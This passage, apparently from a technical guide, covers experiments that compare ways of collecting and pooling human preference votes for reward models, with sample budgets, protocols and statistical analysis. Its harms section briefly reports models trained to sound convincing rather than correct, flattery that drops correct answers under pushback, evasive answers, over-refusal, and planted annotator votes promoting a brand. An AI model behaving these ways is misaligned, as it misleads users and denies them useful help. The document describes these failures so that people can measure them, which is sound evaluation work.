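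The alternative is to ask people who did not contribute to the training data, sampled from the population the policy is meant to serve. They should compare responses from two arms' policies to the same prompt, shown in random order and without saying which policy wrote which. Several people should judge each pair, and the developer should keep their individual votes and enough information to report results by group. Frick and colleagues show that such a test is feasible, though expensive. They collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models, which gives each win rate a margin of error of seven points. The voters were visitors to Chatbot Arena who chose to be there, so they represent its users rather than the public.

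Human raters can also be fooled. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which training on human preferences raised people's ratings of a model's answers by 9.4, while a reliable check of the same answers showed a fall of 1.8. The training had made the answers more convincing but not more correct, so raters' preferences need a separate check against the facts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using adversarial prompts and safety tests alongside human judgements.

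### When pooling people's answers works better

A policy need not learn from individual judgements one at a time, even when the dataset keeps them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer Reddit requests for films, books or music with a list of 20 titles. In the film data, about five people reply to each request on average, and they rarely name the same titles.

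The existing method, Rank-GRPO, turns each reply into a separate training example. The model writes eight lists, and each title earns a reward if the person who wrote that reply named it. Suppose one of five people named a certain film. A list that includes the film is rewarded for it in only one of the five examples, though the list is equally good in all of them. In the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the training signal. More than half the time, all eight lists earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them.

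Li and colleagues' method, ReMaRk, rewards a title if anyone who replied to the request named it, and trains on every request equally often. This cut the share of ties from 55% to 12%. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, ReMaRk needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the older method's score at 2,000 steps. At 2,000 steps, it found 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points more of the titles that people had suggested. Rewarding each title by the share of people who named it worked equally well in the one model size tested over several runs, so the gain came from pooling people's suggestions rather than from the exact formula.

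ReMaRk mostly speeds up training. Once both methods stopped improving, ReMaRk was never significantly worse than the older method, but its lead had often shrunk or vanished. On ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions each answered by about 100 people, ReMaRk was 3.67 points ahead after 250 steps, but the older method later caught up on the test set.

This result may not carry over to reward models, for two reasons. First, ReMaRk takes its rewards directly from people's answers rather than from a learned reward model, and its test score counts the same kind of answers it was rewarded for in training. Li and colleagues partly addressed this overlap with AI judges that never saw the answers. The judges preferred ReMaRk's lists 56% to 58% of the time for a nine-billion-parameter model after 2,000 steps, but rated two fully trained four-billion-parameter models about equal. Second, a list of 20 titles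 can please several people at once, but a single answer to a contested question often can't.

The statistical point carries over more easily. With a fixed reward scale, averaging rewards over people gives the same expected update as drawing one person at random, without the noise from the draw. A developer who uses an ensemble of reward models or a simulated jury to train one policy should therefore score every response with the whole panel instead of picking a different member for each training step.

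### Harms to look for

A policy's average win rate can rise while the policy gets worse in important ways. The table gives a measure for each of the main risks. Each measure should compare the alternative's policy with the consensus arm's policy at the same distance.

| Harm | Measure |
|---|---|
| Worse answers where people agree | Win rate on prompts where a separate panel agreed on what a good answer is |
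| More factual errors | Share of claims that a checker with access to sources finds false |
| More flattery | Share of correct answers that the policy abandons when the user objects |
| Weaker refusals | Share of dangerous requests it fulfils, and share of harmless ones it refuses |
| Vague answers that offend nobody | Share of answers that leave readers unable to state the main point |
| Loss of variety | Number of clearly different answers among ten samples per prompt |
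| One group's gain at another's expense | Win rate among raters from each group |
| Influence by a few annotators | Change in the policy after adding planted votes to the training data |

An evaluation should report refusal rates on both dangerous and harmless requests, because a policy that refuses everything is safe but useless. Dangerous failures may also be rare enough for a test to miss. If a policy fulfils none of 300 dangerous requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Safety deserves particular attention in arms that train on every vote, since a few permissive votes on each dangerous request can weaken the penalty for complying.

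Methods that penalise disagreement are the most likely to reward vague answers. Fang and colleagues scored each response by a low quantile of its predicted distribution instead of its mean, and the gold scores in best-of-N improved. Suppose a direct answer to a political question has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1, while an evasive one has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The direct answer has the higher mean, but at the 25th percentile it scores −0.37 and the evasive one scores −0.03, so the policy learns to evade. Raters should answer a separate question about whether the response took a position, because many of them may find the evasive answer acceptable.

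Soft labels alone don't preserve variety in a policy's answers, because even a reward model that predicts vote shares perfectly can train a policy to almost always give the answer the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a formal style and 40% a casual one, so the correct reward margin is 0.41. If the starting policy uses each style half the time, the fully trained policy's odds of choosing the formal style are exp(0.41/λ) to 1. With λ = 1, it would be formal 60% of the time, matching opinion. With λ = 0.05, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, it would be formal more than 99.9% of the time.

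When groups of raters differ in size, a policy can win overall while losing in the smaller group. If it wins 55% of comparisons among the 80% of raters in one group and 40% among the rest, it wins 52% overall. Reporting results by group requires enough raters from the smaller group, which usually means recruiting more of them than their share of the population and reweighting the overall win rate to correct for it.

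**Coordinated annotators.** People with a shared aim, such as promoting a product, can exploit different methods in different ways:

- With the scaled loss described earlier, a "much better" vote counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. A quarter of the annotators could cancel out the rest by always choosing the stronger answer.
- A reliability model may raise the coordinated group's weight, because people who always agree with one another look accurate.
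- A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward could hand control to a small faction, provided the method recognises it as a group.
- ReMaRk's pooled reward gives full credit to a title that only one person named, so a single self-promoter can add to the list of right answers.

To measure the risk, a developer can have 1%, 5% and 10% of simulated annotators always favour responses that mention an invented brand, retrain each arm and count how often its policy recommends that brand. The test should also concentrate the planted votes on one topic, because if annotators can choose their own tasks, ten people in a pool of 200 (5%) might cast most of the votes on a niche subject. Assigning tasks at random keeps them from choosing which subjects they vote on.

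## Designing a fair comparison

The measures above can show that one arm beats another, but only the design of the experiment can show why. A developer should settle the design in this order before collecting the main data:

1. State the question in one sentence, such as "For the same money, do three votes per pair give a better reward model than one?"
2. Fix the target, because it decides the main measure.
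3. Choose the arms so that any two the developer plans to compare differ in one respect.
4. Equalise what the arms cost.
5. Split the data by prompt and by annotator.
6. Give every arm the same random seeds and the same tuning budget.
7. Write down the results that would count as failure.

A pilot can supply the times and rates of disagreement that these decisions depend on.

### Same votes or new judgements

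Suppose a developer has five votes on each of 2,400 pairs, and trains one reward model on the majority labels and another on the soft labels. Both models learn from the same votes on the same pairs, so any difference between them beyond training noise comes from the aggregation rule. Cheng and colleagues compared majority labels with the full set of labels in this way. This experiment needs no new training votes, and anyone can run it on MultiPref.

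A comparison that reuses the same judgements for every arm can't show whether five votes per pair were worth buying, or whether a different question would have produced better judgements. To test a whole method, the developer has to collect separate judgements for each arm, and should assign both the pairs and the annotators at random.

Every arm should draw its pairs from the same pool. If one arm needs fewer pairs, they should be a random sample of the larger arm's pairs. Each annotator should use only one question format, because someone who has just rated eight attributes may choose differently. If annotators pick their own tasks, careful people may prefer the longer, better-paid one, which would make its arm look better than it should.

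*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible form of random assignment. Each item has set probabilities of getting no human judgement, a cheap comparison of two AI-generated answers, or an expensive correct answer. These probabilities can depend on what the developer already knows about the item, such as its topic, because the analysis can correct for them.

Randomly assigning annotators makes the arms comparable only if there are enough annotators. Suppose annotators vary in how often they choose the longer response, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If 12 people cast each arm's 12,000 votes, the two arms' rates of choosing the longer response will typically differ by about 4 points by chance alone. With 120 people per arm, the difference falls to about 1.3 points.

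The choice of pairs can also decide the result. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated comparisons among 100 items with hidden scores. A tournament that favoured pairs with uncertain outcomes used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while a Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. The experiment ranked a fixed list of items, so the saving may be much smaller for a reward model that has to score new responses. Still, if one arm selects its own pairs, the arm it is compared with should use the same selection rule.

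### Separating format, aggregation and loss

Many comparisons change several things at once. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the options. Suppose a developer wants to test three factors:

- question format: a plain choice, or a five-point scale of strength
- aggregation: one combined label per pair, or every vote
- loss function: cross-entropy, or squared error

This makes eight arms but only two rounds of data collection, because the developer can process each set of judgements in four ways. On the strength scale, the five answers could count as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the combined label would be the average score across judgements, rounded to the nearest of these values. Here are some invented results in log loss on test votes, where lower is better.

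| Format and aggregation | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, combined label | 0.640 | 0.638 |
| Choice, every vote | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| Strength, combined label | 0.636 | 0.634 |
| Strength, every vote | 0.616 | 0.614 |

Keeping every vote lowers the loss by 0.015 on average, asking for preference strength lowers it by 0.009, and changing the loss function lowers it by 0.002. A developer who tested only the top-left and bottom-right arms would see the loss fall by 0.026 and might credit the new loss function, which accounts for only 0.002 of the drop.

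The factors also interact, since keeping every vote helps twice as much with the strength scale (0.020) as with plain choices (0.010). Changing one factor at a time from the top-left arm would give gains of 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002, which total only 0.016.

Sun, Shen and Ton (*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024) took this approach much further. They combined six base language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotation error, four amounts of data, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. The full grid has 12,960 combinations, and they report more than 12,000 runs. They could do this many runs because they trained small reward models on precomputed embeddings of the responses, used a large reward model in place of annotators, and tested with best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning.

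Testing many conditions mattered because the best method depended on them. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but at higher error rates it did worse than a simpler classifier that learned to label each response as a winner or a loser. Sun and colleagues also varied the pairing, and found that comparing responses to different prompts helped most when the responses to a single prompt were too alike. An experiment with one error rate and one kind of pair would have missed these differences. Developers with less computing power can still vary the two conditions most likely to matter to them, such as the amount of data and the level of disagreement.

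### How to spend 12,000 votes

At 50 cents a vote, $6,000 buys 12,000 votes. The table shows three ways to spend them, assuming that 75% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair and that the developer trains on the majority label.

| Votes per pair | Pairs | Labels that match the popular choice | Rough value in error-free labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 75% | 3,000 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 84% | 1,900 |
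| 5 | 2,400 | 90% | 1,500 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb for random label errors, that n labels with accuracy a are worth about n(2a − 1)² perfect ones. Extra votes make each label more accurate, but not by enough to make up for labeling fewer pairs.

One vote per pair is therefore the low-cost baseline that every other method, including the consensus label, has to beat. If soft labels beat majority labels on the 4,000 pairs but lose to single votes on 12,000 pairs, the developer should collect single votes. Single votes also share the main advantage of soft labels, which is that no majority vote inflates the reward margins.

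Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, ran this comparison with the same budget on four language tasks. They trained three models on 12,000 examples with one label each, or on 4,000 examples with the majority of three labels. Single labels won with every model on every task. These are the average scores over the three models on two of the tasks:

| Training data | Offensive language | Inference between sentences |
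|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 examples, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 examples, with 1,000 doubtful ones relabelled | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 examples with gold labels | 82.0 | 59.6 |

The last row exceeds the budget because gold labels took three to five annotations per example. The extra annotations on the same examples added less than a point. In the third row, Chen and colleagues trained a model on single labels, then bought two more labels for each of the 1,000 examples with the largest loss. This did slightly better than single labels alone. In preference data, though, many of the votes with a large loss will come from people with minority tastes, and taking a majority vote on those pairs would erase their preferences.

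These tasks have agreed answers, so their results may not hold for preferences. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) supports the same conclusion in theory, proving that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when worker quality is above a threshold. It also shows how to estimate each worker's quality from single labels, by checking how often the worker agrees with a model trained on everyone's labels. A reliability method therefore needs to beat single votes with annotator identifiers. However, this estimate of quality, like the Dawid-Skene model, can mistake a consistent minority for careless workers.

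Repeat votes also lose value quickly. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three datasets in which three people labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue, and predicted one person's label from the other two. Using the first of those two labels reduced the log loss by 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the dataset. Adding the second reduced it by a further 0.07 to 0.22, a little over a third as much.

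Collecting several votes per pair can be the better choice when producing a pair costs much more than judging it. Suppose each pair consists of two long runs by an AI agent and costs $2 to produce. A $30,000 budget then covers 12,000 pairs with one vote each, 8,571 with three or 6,667 with five. By the same rule of thumb, these are worth about 3,000, 4,050 and 4,190 error-free labels. Several votes also make sense when the developer has only a few thousand real user prompts and can't get more.

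A developer can run a smaller version of this test on existing data. One arm uses a single randomly drawn vote from each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. The other uses all four votes from 2,615 randomly chosen pairs, which makes the annotation cost almost exactly the same. Repeating the draws with different random seeds shows how much the result varies by chance.

### Judgements that take longer

Giving each method the same number of votes favours structured judgements, because each one takes longer. A fair comparison gives each method the same amount of money, which mostly means the same amount of annotator time where annotators earn an hourly wage. In the image study described earlier, judging eight attributes took about three and a half times as long as making an overall choice, so the money for 12,000 overall choices would buy only about 3,400 sets of attribute judgements.

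Dong and colleagues write the constraint for a mixture of two kinds of judgement as

ρ × (number of costly judgements) + (number of cheap judgements) ≤ budget

where ρ is the price of a costly judgement divided by the price of a cheap one. With ρ = 3.5, roughly the ratio in the image study, a budget of 12,000 plain votes could instead buy 1,000 sets of attribute judgements and 8,500 plain votes. A mixture like this deserves its own arm, since a few detailed judgements may provide most of the benefit.

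The cost of each arm should also include training the annotators, settling disputes and collecting judgements that the developer later discards. If a consensus method drops three pairs in ten, the developer has still paid for all ten. The total should include labels from AI models too, although *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes them as often 10 to 100 times cheaper than full human annotation.

A second comparison with equal numbers of pairs can show whether a structured judgement contains more information than a plain choice. This is useful, but it doesn't show which kind of judgement a developer should buy.

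### How many votes the test set needs

All arms and seeds use the same test votes, so their cost is shared and the developer can afford more votes per pair. Whether the extra votes are useful depends on the measure.

For a fixed number of votes, a test that uses log loss, squared error or accuracy against single votes is most precise with one vote on each of as many pairs as possible. More votes on a pair reduce only the noise from who happened to vote, while a new pair also reduces the noise from which prompts are in the test. Using majority labels doesn't change this much. If two arms differ in how they rank pairs on which annotators split 60–40, detecting the difference with majorities of five takes about 30% as many pairs as with single votes, but five times as many votes on each, or about 1.5 times as many votes in total.

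In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off by simulation. They drew responses for a panel of people and two models. One model answered exactly as the people did, and the other's answers had random noise mixed in. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that reliably identified the better model. Total variation, in the last column, is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares.

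| Dataset behind the simulation | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive language across cultures | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

In their plain-language article *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that three to five raters are often too few and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible for the same budget.

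Developers shouldn't copy these numbers directly. A test with 1,000 ratings and 120 per item contains only about eight items. That is enough in a simulation where the worse model is equally noisy on every kind of item, but a real reward model may do well on recipes and badly on legal advice. The simulated models also produced random votes, whereas a reward model outputs a probability.

Large panels are needed partly because the absolute difference is misleading with few votes. If 60% of people prefer a response, a correct prediction of 60% has an average absolute difference of 0.48 from a single vote. An overconfident prediction of 95% averages only 0.41, so it wrongly looks better. Squared error ranks the two predictions correctly (0.24 against 0.36), even with one vote per pair.

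The test set still needs more votes per pair than the training set. During training, the errors in single votes average out over thousands of similar pairs. But the developer can't tell from one vote whether people agree on a particular test pair, and so can't identify the unanimous pairs on which an alternative might do harm. Estimating the noise floor requires at least two votes on a pair, and a majority label requires three or more. If people split 60–40 on a pair, it will look unanimous about 9% of the time with five votes and 0.6% of the time with ten.

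A reasonable compromise is five votes on each of 2,400 test pairs, which costs as much as one arm's training data. A developer who mainly wants to detect contested pairs could choose ten votes on each of 1,200 pairs instead.

These calculations treat every vote as coming from a different person, but one rater may judge many pairs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this affects results, using safety ratings from 123 people who all judged the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for each person's rating habits. In another dataset, the same people labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

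The developer should record a persistent identifier for every annotator, recruit many people, and assign annotators to each pair separately. If the same five people judge the same 20 pairs, their quirks will affect all 20 results.

### Splitting the data

Every pair from the same prompt should go into the same split, along with pairs from close rewordings of that prompt and from other turns of the same conversation. Developers can find rewordings by grouping prompts with similar embeddings, then assign each group to a single split.

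Leakage between training and test data favors arms that train on more distinct pairs. Suppose a single-vote arm trains on 12,000 pairs, and 10% of the test prompts have one near-copy among them. If a repeat-vote arm trains on a random 2,400 of those pairs, its training data will contain near-copies of only about 2% of the test prompts. The single-vote arm could then win partly through memorization, and a developer might wrongly conclude that repeat votes are a waste of money.

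Splitting by annotator also matters, because a reward model can score higher on the test by learning the habits of people who cast both the training and test votes. A claim about the public requires a test with new prompts and new people. A personalised method for existing users needs new prompts but the same people, while one for future users needs the test on unseen annotators described earlier.

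The developer needs a small tuning set that is separate from the training and test sets, in addition to the pairs set aside for fitting temperatures. With public datasets, the developer also needs to check whether any off-the-shelf reward model used as a starting point has already trained on the test pairs.

The test question should match the target, whatever format each arm used in training. If the target is the share of people who prefer each response, the test should simply ask people which response they prefer. Asking them to rate eight attributes instead might favour the arm trained on such ratings. No arm's filter should be applied to the test set.

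### Tuning, seeds and outside labels

A new method often looks better because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Suppose the baseline gets six tuning runs and the new method gets 30, but the settings make no real difference and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The baseline's best run will be about 0.6 points above its average, and the new method's best run will be about 1.0 points above its own. Picking the winning settings on the test set would therefore give the new method a false lead of about 0.4 points.

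Each arm should get the same number of tuning runs, scored on the separate tuning set with the main measure. Chen and colleagues gave each method six runs, from three learning rates and two other settings, and left method-specific settings at their published values. If a method has an extra setting that needs tuning, those runs should count toward the same total.

The developer should also tune the number of training steps. An arm with 12,000 pairs and an arm with 2,400 will reach their best scores at different points in training, so training both for the same number of epochs could put one at a disadvantage. After tuning, the developer should retrain each arm with at least five random seeds and keep every result, including the bad ones.

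**Outside labels.** Some methods depend on a small amount of extra information, which can have a large effect. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how carefully chatbot users choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's response with probability

½ + η (μ − ½)

where η is the user's attentiveness and μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, the user could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. The votes can't distinguish the two cases. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

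If an alternative method uses expert labels, the consensus baseline should get the same labels, perhaps to screen out careless annotators. The same applies to scores from an outside reward model, written user profiles and known answers. If the baseline cannot use the information, the developer should at least spend an equal amount on more votes for the baseline.

### Simulated annotators

Simulated votes can reveal errors in an experiment before the developer pays for real ones. The developer invents a population, generates its votes on the planned pairs and runs every arm from start to finish. Because the developer knows the true preferences, some results are predictable:

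| Simulated population | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Every vote is a coin toss | No arm gets a test log loss clearly below 0.693 |
| Everyone shares one taste and errs more on close pairs | Single votes on 12,000 pairs match or beat the multi-vote arms |
| One annotator in five clicks at random | Reliability weighting improves on equal weights |
| 60% prefer long responses and 40% prefer short ones | Soft labels predict shares better than majority labels, and personalised models beat pooled ones |

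If an arm's log loss is below 0.693, the score for always predicting 50%, when the votes are coin tosses, test votes have probably leaked into training. If a method doesn't outperform the others in the population it was designed for, the code may have a bug or the experiment may be too small.

A simulation can't show which population real annotators resemble. Sun and colleagues' simulated annotators all shared one underlying score for each response and made more mistakes when two scores were close. Their 12,000 runs are therefore very informative about annotation errors but not about lasting differences in taste. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) notes that simulated labels are also more plentiful than human ones, less noisy, and often in a more informative form, such as exact scores. Language models simulating users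 have their own biases, as the PRISM-X simulations showed. Researchers should use simulations to check whether an experiment is ready to run, then use people's votes to choose the best method.

### Writing the plan down first

The table of thresholds for reward models has 11 measures. An alternative no better than the consensus label would have a 43% chance of at least one false success if each measure had an independent 5% chance of favouring it by luck. A developer who chooses the main measure after seeing the results can almost always find something to report.

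Preregistration prevents the developer from adjusting the analysis to fit the results. Before collecting the main data, the developer files a dated plan that nobody can change unnoticed. The plan should name one main measure, the comparisons between arms, the smallest gain that would justify the cost, and the sample size needed to detect it. It should also fix the rules for excluding annotators and pairs, because removing "careless" people after seeing the results can easily change which arm wins.

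The plan should state what the developer will do after each possible result. If the developer would do the same thing whether or not the alternative fails, the experiment isn't worth running. Unexpected findings are still worth reporting, but as ideas for the next experiment. For example, if soft labels turn out to help only on medical questions, the developer should run a new test on medical questions before changing the product.

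### An example protocol

This protocol is for a general-purpose assistant. It assumes that a plain choice costs 50 cents, and that in a pilot a plain choice took 40 seconds and a choice with a strength rating took 50 seconds.

| Step | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | For the same money, do repeat votes or strength ratings predict users' opinions better than one plain vote per pair? |
| Target | The share of users who prefer each response |
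| Arm A | 12,000 pairs with one plain vote each |
| Arm B | A random 4,000 of those pairs with three votes each, as majority labels |
| Arm C | The same votes as B, as soft labels |
| Arm D | A random 9,600 of A's pairs, each with one choice and its strength, as soft labels |
| Arm E | The same judgements as D, with the strength removed |
| Comparisons | C with B for the aggregation rule; C with A for the value of repeat votes; D with E for the use of strength; D with A for the strength question as a whole |
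| Annotators | 360 people, assigned at random: 160 for A to C, 80 for D and E, 20 for tuning and 100 for the test |
| Splits | Similar prompts stay together; 12,000 pairs for training, 800 for tuning, 800 for fitting temperatures and 2,400 for the test |
| Test votes | Five plain choices per test pair, and one per pair in the two smaller sets |
| Cost | $22,800: $10,000 for A to C, which share the first vote on B's pairs; $6,000 for D and E; $6,800 for tuning and test votes |
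| Training | The same base model and cross-entropy loss throughout; six tuning runs and then five seeds per arm, or 55 runs in total |
| Check before collection | Run all five arms on the four simulated populations |
| Main measure | Log loss on individual test votes, after fitting a temperature for each arm |
| Success | C or D scores at least 0.005 below A |
| Failure despite a better log loss | Accuracy falls by more than 1 point on unanimous pairs, or by more than 2 points for any group named in the plan |
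| Policy test | For A and any arm that succeeds, best-of-64 on 500 new prompts, judged by new raters |
| Decision | If neither C nor D succeeds, collect single plain votes, even if C beats B |

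## Analysing the results

The protocol above produces 12,000 test votes: five on each of the 2,400 test pairs, from 100 annotators who cast about 120 votes each. Treating these votes as independent makes the results look much more certain than they are, because many of them share a pair, prompt or annotator.

### Why 12,000 votes are not 12,000 observations

The comparison between two arms uses the difference in their losses on each vote. The five votes on a pair share the same two predictions, so their differences tend to have the same sign. Two pairs from one prompt also tend to give similar results. An annotator who nearly always picks the longer response will favour whichever arm scores long responses higher across all 120 votes.

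Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula for the variance of an average in data of this kind. For this test it is

variance = (5 × pair variance + 120 × annotator variance + residual variance) / 12,000

The multipliers are the numbers of votes that share a pair or an annotator. If pairs account for 20% of the variance in the differences, annotators for 2%, and the residual for 78%, the bracket comes to 1.00 + 2.40 + 0.78 = 4.18. A naive analysis, which ignores this grouping, would use 1. The true error bars are therefore about twice as wide as the naive ones (√4.18 = 2.04), and a naive test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 34% of the time.

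Annotators contribute more than half of the total error here, although they cause only 2% of the variance. To reduce their part of the error, researchers would have to recruit more people rather than collect more votes from the same 100.

The corrections are often large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured them on three benchmarks with related questions. The correct standard error was three times the naive one for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and almost twice the naive one for MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages. For the third benchmark, the correction was only 10%.

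The same problem affects policy tests that use AI judges. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), differences between three judges made up 44% of the variance in a safety evaluation, and differences between judges that were specific to particular items made up another 17%. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also finds that disagreement between judges adds error that cannot be removed by adding more items.

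### Start with paired differences

Each arm should score the same test pairs, and the analysis should use the difference in loss between the arms on each pair. Some pairs are hard for every model, and taking the difference removes most of that shared difficulty.

For example, suppose each arm's log loss has a standard deviation of 0.30 across pairs, and the two arms' losses have a correlation of 0.95. The per-pair differences then have a standard deviation of 0.30 × √(2 × 0.05) = 0.095, and with 2,400 pairs their mean has a standard error of 0.0019. An unpaired comparison of the two averages would have a standard error of 0.0087, so it would probably miss a gain of 0.005.

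Pairing helps most when the models are alike, as two arms with the same base model usually are, and less when they are unrelated. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six public models on 1,497 questions and found that five of the 15 differences were significant with or without pairing.

If several pairs share a prompt, the standard error should treat the prompt as the unit. Miller's formula for this amounts to

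standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over prompts of (sum of deviations within the prompt)²)

where n is the number of pairs and a deviation is a pair's difference minus the overall average difference. Two pairs from one prompt with deviations of 0.1 each contribute 0.2² = 0.04 to the sum. As separate prompts they would contribute only 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

### Resample prompts and annotators

The formula above handles prompts but not annotators, who each judge many prompts. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap handles both:

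1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test set. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw annotators in the same way.
3. Count each vote as many times as its prompt was drawn, multiplied by the number of times its annotator was drawn. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a participant drawn twice and an item drawn three times give six copies of their shared data.
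4. Recalculate the difference between the arms.
5. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap is exactly right for such data. This one makes the intervals somewhat too wide because it adds 2 to each multiplier in the variance formula, so the residual counts three times instead of once. In the example above, the bracket would be 7 × 0.20 + 122 × 0.02 + 3 × 0.78 = 6.18 instead of 4.18, and the interval would be 22% too wide. Owen notes that subtracting twice the naive variance corrects this. Here that gives 6.18 − 2 = 4.18, but with real data the corrected variance can occasionally be negative.

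*Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the method to three or more recurring factors. With three, the method can count the residual variance seven times, so adding training seeds as a third factor could make the interval much too wide. Seeds are better handled separately.

What to resample depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Resampling only annotators gives an interval for the prompts in the dataset. A claim about future users and prompts requires resampling both annotators and prompts.

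### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates how much pairs, prompts and annotators each contribute to the variation in the results, and can test whether an alternative works better on some kinds of pair. For accuracy, the simplest version uses only the pairs that the two arms rank differently, because pairs they rank the same way can't affect the accuracy gap. Each vote on the pairs used agrees with exactly one arm.

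Let P be the probability that a vote agrees with the alternative arm. The model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × contested + prompt + pair + annotator

- **β₀** is the alternative's advantage on pairs where people agree. Zero means that votes side with the two arms equally often.
- **contested** is 1 for a contested pair and 0 for the rest, and **β₁** is the extra advantage on contested pairs.
- **prompt** and **pair** are random effects, one for each prompt and one for each pair within it. They allow votes on the same material to lean the same way.
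- **annotator** is a random effect for each person, which allows for habits such as always choosing the longer response.

In the R package lme4, the right-hand side of the model formula is `contested + (1 | prompt) + (1 | prompt:pair) + (1 | annotator)`.

The developer can estimate the overall advantage by leaving out the contested term. A β₀ of 0.20 then means that about 55% of votes on a typical disputed pair agree with the alternative. If the arms rank 15% of pairs differently, the accuracy gap is roughly 15% × (55% − 45%) = 1.5 percentage points. For log loss, the developer can fit a linear model of the loss difference on each vote, using the same terms and including all pairs.

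Adding a term for the annotator's group to the model can show whether the advantage differs between groups. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) uses a similar model for judgements of online posts. It has random effects for posts and raters, and for each community it estimates how the judgements of raters who share that community's identity differ from those of other raters.

Comparing more than two arms at once requires a larger model, and it is easy to leave out a necessary term. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a random effect for each subject area but none for each question, and the standard error of a difference was 0.0157, close to the unpaired figure. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, almost the same as in the paired test. When each pair has several votes, the model also needs terms that let the difference between arms vary by pair and by annotator. Without them, it treats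 five votes on one pair as five independent comparisons of the arms.

The software can also fail without an obvious error. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, it estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the data had clusters, which reduced the model to an ordinary regression. NIST finds that mixed models often give more precise estimates than simple averages but rely on more assumptions. If the model and the bootstrap give noticeably different results, it is safer to rely on the bootstrap.

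### Add the variation between training seeds

The bootstrap treats the trained reward models as fixed, so its interval doesn't include variation between training runs. Repeating the training with new seeds captures that variation. However, as Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, every run is tested on the same questions, so the spread between runs doesn't include variation from the choice of test questions.

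Wang's example compares two training runs on 500 programming tasks at many points in training. One run was ahead throughout, but a paired bootstrap on single checkpoints put its lead at only 1.7 standard errors, which is less decisive than it looks on a graph. Averaging each task's results over five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the noise and raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

For reward models, the developer should average each vote's loss over an arm's five seeds and run the paired analysis on those averages. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead would create an ensemble, which usually has a lower log loss than its members and isn't what the developer plans to use.

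The variance between seeds then adds to the variance from the test votes. If log loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.003, five seeds per arm give a standard error of 0.003 × √(2/5) = 0.0019. The test pairs contribute another 0.0019, so the total standard error is √(0.0019² + 0.0019²) = 0.0027. A gain of 0.005 is now less than two standard errors. With only five seeds, the estimate of 0.003 is rough, so the interval should be a little wider than the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side.

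A simple check is to run the whole analysis on two sets of seeds from the same arm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from one model. If such comparisons are significant much more than 5% of the time, the error bars are too narrow.

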